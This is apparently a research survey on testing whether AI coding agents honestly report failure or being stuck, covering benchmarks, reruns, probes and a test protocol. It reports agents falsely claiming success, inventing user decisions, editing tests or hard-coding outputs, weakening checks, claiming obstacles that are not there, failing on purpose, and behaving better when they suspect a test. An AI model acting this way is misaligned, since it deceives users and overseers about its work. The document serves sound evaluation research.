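To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, reach a point where a report could begin, start the report and finish it. In a grid puzzle, models rarely checked their answers until Feng and colleagues added examples of checking to the training.

In Countdown, models nearly always reached a point where they could have admitted failure, but they differed in what they wrote next. In their training examples, each failure report began with a new paragraph. When Feng and colleagues inserted just that paragraph break after a failed attempt, the average admission rate rose from 71 to 83 percent, and the standard deviation between models fell from 16 to 7 points. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not consistently raise the rate further. Supplying the first two words of the report raised it by another 14 points.

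The model's main difficulty in Countdown was therefore starting the report. Similarly, agents in the scripted scheduling scenarios often failed to report their stage even when told what it was. The Countdown result doesn't show whether a silent model had recognised its mistake, because a message from outside may work differently from the model's own judgement. The paragraph break is also specific to this training format, as a larger model wrote its reports without one.

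### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Directly rewarding a model for admitting that it is stuck can work, but only while the model still sometimes admits it. In programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a reward could not bring back truthful failure reports once the model had stopped producing them, just as GracefulRL can't push towards success in a batch that contains no successes.

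Their alternative, anchoring, penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. They applied the penalty only to attempts that failed but were in the correct format. Anchoring does not require anyone to define or score good admissions of being stuck, but the starting model must already make them.

| Setting | Spread in admissions, without → with anchoring | Change in problems solved |
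|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19 → 9 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | Falls to about 30% of its former size | −8.3 points |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28 → 9 points | +6.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation between training runs. Part of the reduction in the first row comes from slower learning, since models that have changed less also differ less from each other. The unanchored models had a spread of 14 points when they solved about as many problems as the anchored ones, so anchoring still reduced the spread by about a third.

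It may be hard to get stability from the penalty without also slowing the model's learning on the puzzle. Applying the penalty only to the short stretch around the start of the report had no clear effect. Applying it only to the reasoning in failed attempts gave about the same stability as the full method, but slowed learning about as much. The model learns to solve the puzzle by changing that same reasoning, so a penalty that limits those changes can slow learning as well as prevent instability.

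The 7B model solved more problems with anchoring, but this result comes from one model on one task. Its average admission rate also rose, from 32 to 80 percent by the main measure. The share of failures in which it gave a wrong answer without comment fell from 21 to 2 percent, and the share in which it falsely claimed success fell from 27 to 14 percent.

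## Testing whether a report of being stuck is honest

Suppose the coding agent stops at step 50 and reports that it cannot repair the last six tests. The report is false if the agent still had a good chance of repairing them. It is a mistake if the agent didn't realise this, and dishonest if the agent had good grounds to think it could succeed but said otherwise, perhaps because its training rewarded stopping. A false claim of success can also be either mistaken or dishonest. Showing that a report is false requires knowing the true state of the task, and showing that it is dishonest also requires evidence of what the agent had grounds to believe when it wrote the report.

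Honest mistakes are common. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their own error in 76 percent of cases. They still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed the error.

Nobody can observe an agent's beliefs directly, so testers mostly look at what it had read before it wrote the report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions by the AI research lab Transluce, treats a false claim as a possible mistake only if the agent had seen something it could have misread, such as an exit code or a partial output. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent wrote down a specific choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved a file of product decisions the user had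 never made. In another, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it could not open the page. It had written the link into the code and seen the update go live, so it had some basis for the claim, and Transluce did not count the case as severe.

The available tests differ in how much they establish:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model a failed tool call and read its reply | Whether it reports a failure it has been shown | Whether it would have found the failure itself |
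| Set an impossible task | That any claim of success is false | Whether the agent noticed the obstacle |
| Compare the report with the transcript | Whether the agent did the work it describes | Facts that never entered the transcript |
| Continue the run many times from a saved state | Whether this agent could still have succeeded | Other approaches, and failing on purpose |
| Read the model's activations | Whether they contain information about the failure | Whether the model could use that information |

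### Tool failures the model has been shown

The September 2026 benchmark of failed tool calls by Zhu and colleagues covers pages that don't load, missing attachments, crashed programs, denied permissions and out-of-date data. Six models answered each of the 100 scenarios twice under each of three instructions, and people scored the 3,600 responses.

| Instruction | False success | Invented details | Useful responses |
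|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also make no unsupported claims and disclose limits | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The plain request for transparency worked much better for some models than others, cutting false success from 34.0 to 3.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 but only from 26.5 to 20.5 percent for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's false success rate exceeded 2 percent. The fields came with new wording and stricter rules, so the experiment can't show which part of the change helped.

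A tool failed in every scenario, so a model that always reported a failure would have scored perfectly on false success. Zhu and colleagues point out that they would need matching scenarios with working tools to test whether the stricter instructions make models report failures that did not happen.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested failures that are harder to notice. Each of its 1,024 items requires an exact value, such as a bank balance, from a tool that returns something unusable. The main results cover the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to supply that value. Under a typical operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but returned a redacted value, 45.3 percent of the model's replies were dishonest by the paper's definition. The rate was 23.3 percent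 for corrupted values and 3.5 percent for tool output that broke off before the value.

Some of these replies may be honest mistakes. A model that gives "#Zx!!" as a bank balance may not have recognised it as an error. The same model correctly reported every failure that was openly signalled, so its main problem here seems to be recognising errors. The responses that Zhu and colleagues collected are better evidence of concealment, because the failure was plain and the false claims came mostly when the user pushed for an answer or asked the model to hide the problem.

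Sethi and colleagues also counted replies that withheld the value but invented a reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from an agent whose tool existed to do that. Such a reply resembles a false claim of being stuck, because the agent blames an obstacle that isn't there. These replies were rare, at most 1.7 percent under the prompts without added safeguards that the researchers checked in full. They were also hard to score. For the other 336 items, the tool did not offer the requested value, yet the judge model labelled some truthful refusals as invented excuses. A person checked ten of those labels and rejected them all. A tester therefore has to know which tools the agent had before calling its excuse false.

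Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced dishonest replies from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Every tool in the benchmark failed, so "FAILED" was always the right answer.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

An impossible task also tests whether the agent can find the obstacle. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, alters the tests of existing coding tasks, either by making a test expect a wrong value or by adding a check that contradicts an existing one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that no correct solution can pass, so any reported success must come from a shortcut. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), agents commonly edited the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs instead of reporting the contradiction.

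The task also has to be impossible for the intended reason. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used these tasks to test models for cheating. It had to drop 54 of the 348 tasks with a wrong value and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent could truthfully report such a file as broken without noticing the planted contradiction.

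SpecGuard can prove that a task contradicts itself before any agent attempts it. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the specification and the tests cannot both hold, Lean produces a certificate of the conflict. The tester can rely on this certificate instead of a model's opinion that the task is broken, but still has to trust that the specification matches the description.

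In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three models solve tasks, then made the tasks impossible by removing the tools that all the successful runs had used. The models under test had to judge whether each of the resulting 1,036 tasks was feasible and reply "STOP" if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5 percent of them and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9 percent.

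A task may still be possible without a tool that three models happened to use. People checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that about 94 percent were impossible. If the other 6 percent were possible, a perfect agent would have continued on those. Allowing for this, GPT-5.5 still went wrong on at least (23.5 − 6) / 94, or about 19 percent, of the impossible tasks.

Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 percent. The pair may have become better at judging when to stop, or just more willing to stop. Distinguishing the two would require counting how often the same pair stopped on the original, solvable tasks. The success rate on those tasks isn't enough, because needless stops and ordinary failures lower it equally.

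### Comparing the report with the transcript

Most tasks are possible but long, and an agent may do only part of the work and report that it did all of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures this with OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. A program counts a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appears only in that file. A judge model then compares the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

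Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of reviews. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files:

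| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Those that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but their readers knew someone still had to look at the rest.

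This test doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, because the agent's tool calls show what it read. But the test can't prove that the agent lied. The agent may not have checked its tool calls before writing the report, or it may have repeated a false statement from a subagent to which it had delegated part of the review. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the use of subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

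Good results on impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported reducing false claims by its o3 model through training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, since nobody has tested the same models without it.

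A checker can also compare individual claims in a report with what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's request remained unfinished.

Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a checklist of such errors. It found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims without giving it the checklist, it found 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. But they scored the detector only on claims that the transcript could settle. A transcript may be of little use when success depends on the contents of a database. Advani found that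 on one such set of tasks, the best judge model separated true from false success with an AUROC of only 0.54.

### Why the rates range from 2 to 80 percent

Transluce used judge models to search 8,600 real sessions from its own staff and from SWE-chat, a public collection. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8 percent contained severe overselling, and 1.9 percent contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work. These rates are lower than OverclaimBench's, but the studies counted different things.

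| Study | Counted out of | Counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | False claim of completeness, or silence about the gap | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All reviews | False claim of completeness | 35.9% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Replies to a redacted value marked "ok" | Unsupported value or invented excuse | 45.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Replies to a visible tool failure, ordinary instruction | False success | 22.8% |
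| Yang and colleagues | Work reports from SWE-chat | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

The largest gap comes from counting only severe cases. Transluce called a case severe only if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. Without that condition, the rate in the same sessions is 34.7 percent, close to the figure that Yang and colleagues obtained from the same collection. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a whole session gives an agent more chances to oversell than a single report does.

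The measured rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made their reviews large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so their 80.4 percent is not an estimate for everyday work. Zhu and colleagues' average depends heavily on their mix of prompts, since false success reached 85 percent for the first three models when the user forced a choice.

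The users and models also differed. Transluce found overselling in only 5.7 percent of its own staff's sessions, and severe cases in 0.1 percent. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the Claude models in OverclaimBench. To know the rate for a particular agent, an operator has to measure it on that agent's work.

### Continuing the run after a claim of being stuck

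The studies so far mostly catch claims that are too favourable. To check a claim of being stuck, the tester can restore the saved state and let the agent continue many times, as in measuring the chance of success. If each rerun succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent reruns all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that *n* failures leave open at 95 percent confidence:

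p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reruns, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

(Ruan and colleagues use the same formula to work out how many successful runs an operator needs to certify a rule for early stopping.)

If the coding agent claims to be stuck at step 50, 59 reruns of up to 50 steps each can take 2,950 steps. An operator with many such claims can instead pick 59 at random and rerun the task behind each one once. If no rerun succeeds, the agent's average chance of success across all the tasks it claimed to be stuck on is below 5 percent, with the same confidence. But this doesn't show which claims were false, if any were.

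A single success on a rerun doesn't refute an agent's report that it is stuck. Suppose the operator calls an agent stuck when its chance of success is 5 percent or less. At exactly 5 percent, 20 reruns produce three or more successes 7.5 percent of the time and four or more 1.6 percent of the time, so rejecting the report at the usual 5 percent level takes at least four successes.

A few reruns can easily mislead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed ten attempts by one model to fix each of 500 software bugs, and the model fixed 40.6 percent of the bugs in some attempts but not others. An agent that fixes a bug once in ten attempts on average will fail 20 reruns in a row about 12 percent of the time.

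The saved state should come from just before the agent reported being stuck. Otherwise the agent will read its own report and may repeat it, just as models in the scripted scheduling scenarios repeated a false report of completion whenever someone asked again. The harness also has to make the agent use its remaining budget, or every rerun may end with the same report.

Reruns test only what this agent does from this state. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 coding agents on 500 bugs and found 416 that some agents solved and others did not. An agent may therefore be right that it is stuck even though the task is possible. Trying other agents helps, but it can't prove that a task is impossible. There were 55 bugs that no agent solved, yet 12 of them needed no more than ten changes in a single file.

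A more serious problem is that a model that fails on purpose can fail all 59 reruns, making its false claim look well supported. A different model could continue from the same state, but its success might only show that it is more capable. A better check is to change the agent's incentive to fail. If the agent gets credit for reporting that it is stuck, the tester can withdraw that credit in half of the reruns and tell the agent so. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 59 reruns without the credit and in none of 59 with it, it had the ability all along. An unchanged result would be weaker evidence that the agent is really stuck, because it might have some other reason to fail.

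### Reading the activations

The activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may show what information it had. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations from many runs whose outcomes are known. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes such a probe for finding the step that caused a run to fail. A model reads the transcript once, and the researchers save its activations at the last token of every step. They label the step that caused the failure and train the probe to identify it. The study's other method, grafting, tests whether making this information available to the model improves its answers. This test matters because a probe may extract information that the model itself cannot use.

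Ruan and colleagues used probes to predict failure from the first round, but the probes may only have detected which tasks were hard. Their three models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, crafted items in a text-based game or shopped online. After one round, the probes did at least as well as a predictor based on the agent's behaviour did two or three rounds later. They never tested a probe on a task from its training data, so the probes could not have relied on memorised tasks, but a probe could still have learned that requests with certain wording tend to fail.

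Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' near-chance result within tasks doesn't rule out a weak signal. On one of their two models, the experiment could reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher. They also looked only at the first ten turns, and a probe might do better at the end of a run, when the agent writes its report.

Suppose a probe gives a 90 percent chance that a run has failed, but the agent reports success. The probe may be wrong, or the agent may be unable to use the information when it writes the report. The report is dishonest only if the agent could have used the information but left it out. The mismatch between the probe and the report isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

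An experiment that changed only the pressure on the model would come closer to testing honesty. The tester could show the model the same failed tool call twice, once with a neutral request and once with a request to hide the failure. Suppose the model reported failure the first time and success the second, while the probe's reading for failure stayed at 90 percent. The first report would show that the model could report the failure, and the steady reading would rule out a loss of information as the reason for the change. The same method would work for a false claim of being stuck if the tester used a probe that predicts success and gave the model an incentive to stop.

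Other internal signals are harder to interpret. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested three small models on two self-contradictory coding tasks, with 32 runs per task for each model. A pattern of activity that the researchers associate with fear rose in all three models as their attempts kept failing. This rise might help an operator detect trouble, but a long series of error messages on a solvable task could also cause it. To show that the models had recognised that the tasks were impossible, researchers would need to compare the results with those from solvable tasks that produced as many errors.

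### A protocol that counts both errors

An agent that reports being stuck on every task never hides a failure, and one that always claims success never makes a false claim of being stuck. A test has to count both errors, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) does by pairing tasks in which an agent should act with tasks in which it should hold back. For the coding agent, the protocol could look like this:

1. **Build matched pairs.** Each solvable task gets a twin that differs by one obstacle, such as a contradictory test or a missing tool. The tester confirms that a known solution passes the first and that nothing legitimate can pass the second. Some obstacles should be hard to notice, because models may report open error messages correctly and miss a bad value marked "ok".
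2. **Use the same report form for both.** The agent states its status, its evidence, what remains undone and what should happen next.
3. **Settle the true state first.** An outside check reads the result, and the harness saves the transcript, before anyone looks at the agent's report.
4. **Count hidden failures.** These are failed runs in which the agent claims success or doesn't mention the failure. They include failures on the solvable tasks.
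5. **Count false claims of being stuck.** A known solution shows that a task is possible, but the agent may still be stuck with its own approach. The tester therefore reruns the agent from just before each claim, or reruns a random sample of claims.
6. **Sort the false reports by their grounds.** The tester records whether the agent had seen the decisive evidence, had some basis for its error, or had no basis at all.

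The tester should repeat all these tests after every new training run, since nearly identical runs can produce models that differ widely in how often they admit failure.

The share of stuck reports that an operator can believe depends on how often the agent is really stuck, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose an agent hides 10 percent of the runs in which it is stuck and wrongly claims to be stuck in 10 percent of the runs that could succeed. If 20 runs in 100 are really stuck, it reports 18 of those and adds 8 false claims, so 31 percent of its stuck reports are false. If only 5 in 100 are stuck, it makes about 4.5 true reports and 9.5 false ones, so 68 percent are false.

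A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Planted contradictions and tools that fail every time can look artificial. Smyth and colleagues used neutral requests and the companies' own agent software, and they did not question the agent afterwards. False claims made during a test still show that the agent will make them, but recognition is a bigger problem for good results, because an agent may report honestly only when it suspects that someone is checking.

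To check for this, the tester can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and score those runs separately. Suppose 40 of 100 failed runs contain such a remark and none of them hides the failure, while 12 of the other 60 do. The overall rate of hidden failures is then 12 percent, but the rate among runs without such a remark is 20 percent. This method can't detect a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

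An agent is less likely to recognise a test built from real sessions, which is one reason Transluce used them. A tester can cut a recorded session just after a genuine failure and have the agent write the next report many times. The tester can also run the same detector on these reports and on the agent's live work, then compare the results. If the agent hides failures much more often in live work of similar difficulty, the test results are too favourable, whether or not the cause is that the agent recognised the test.
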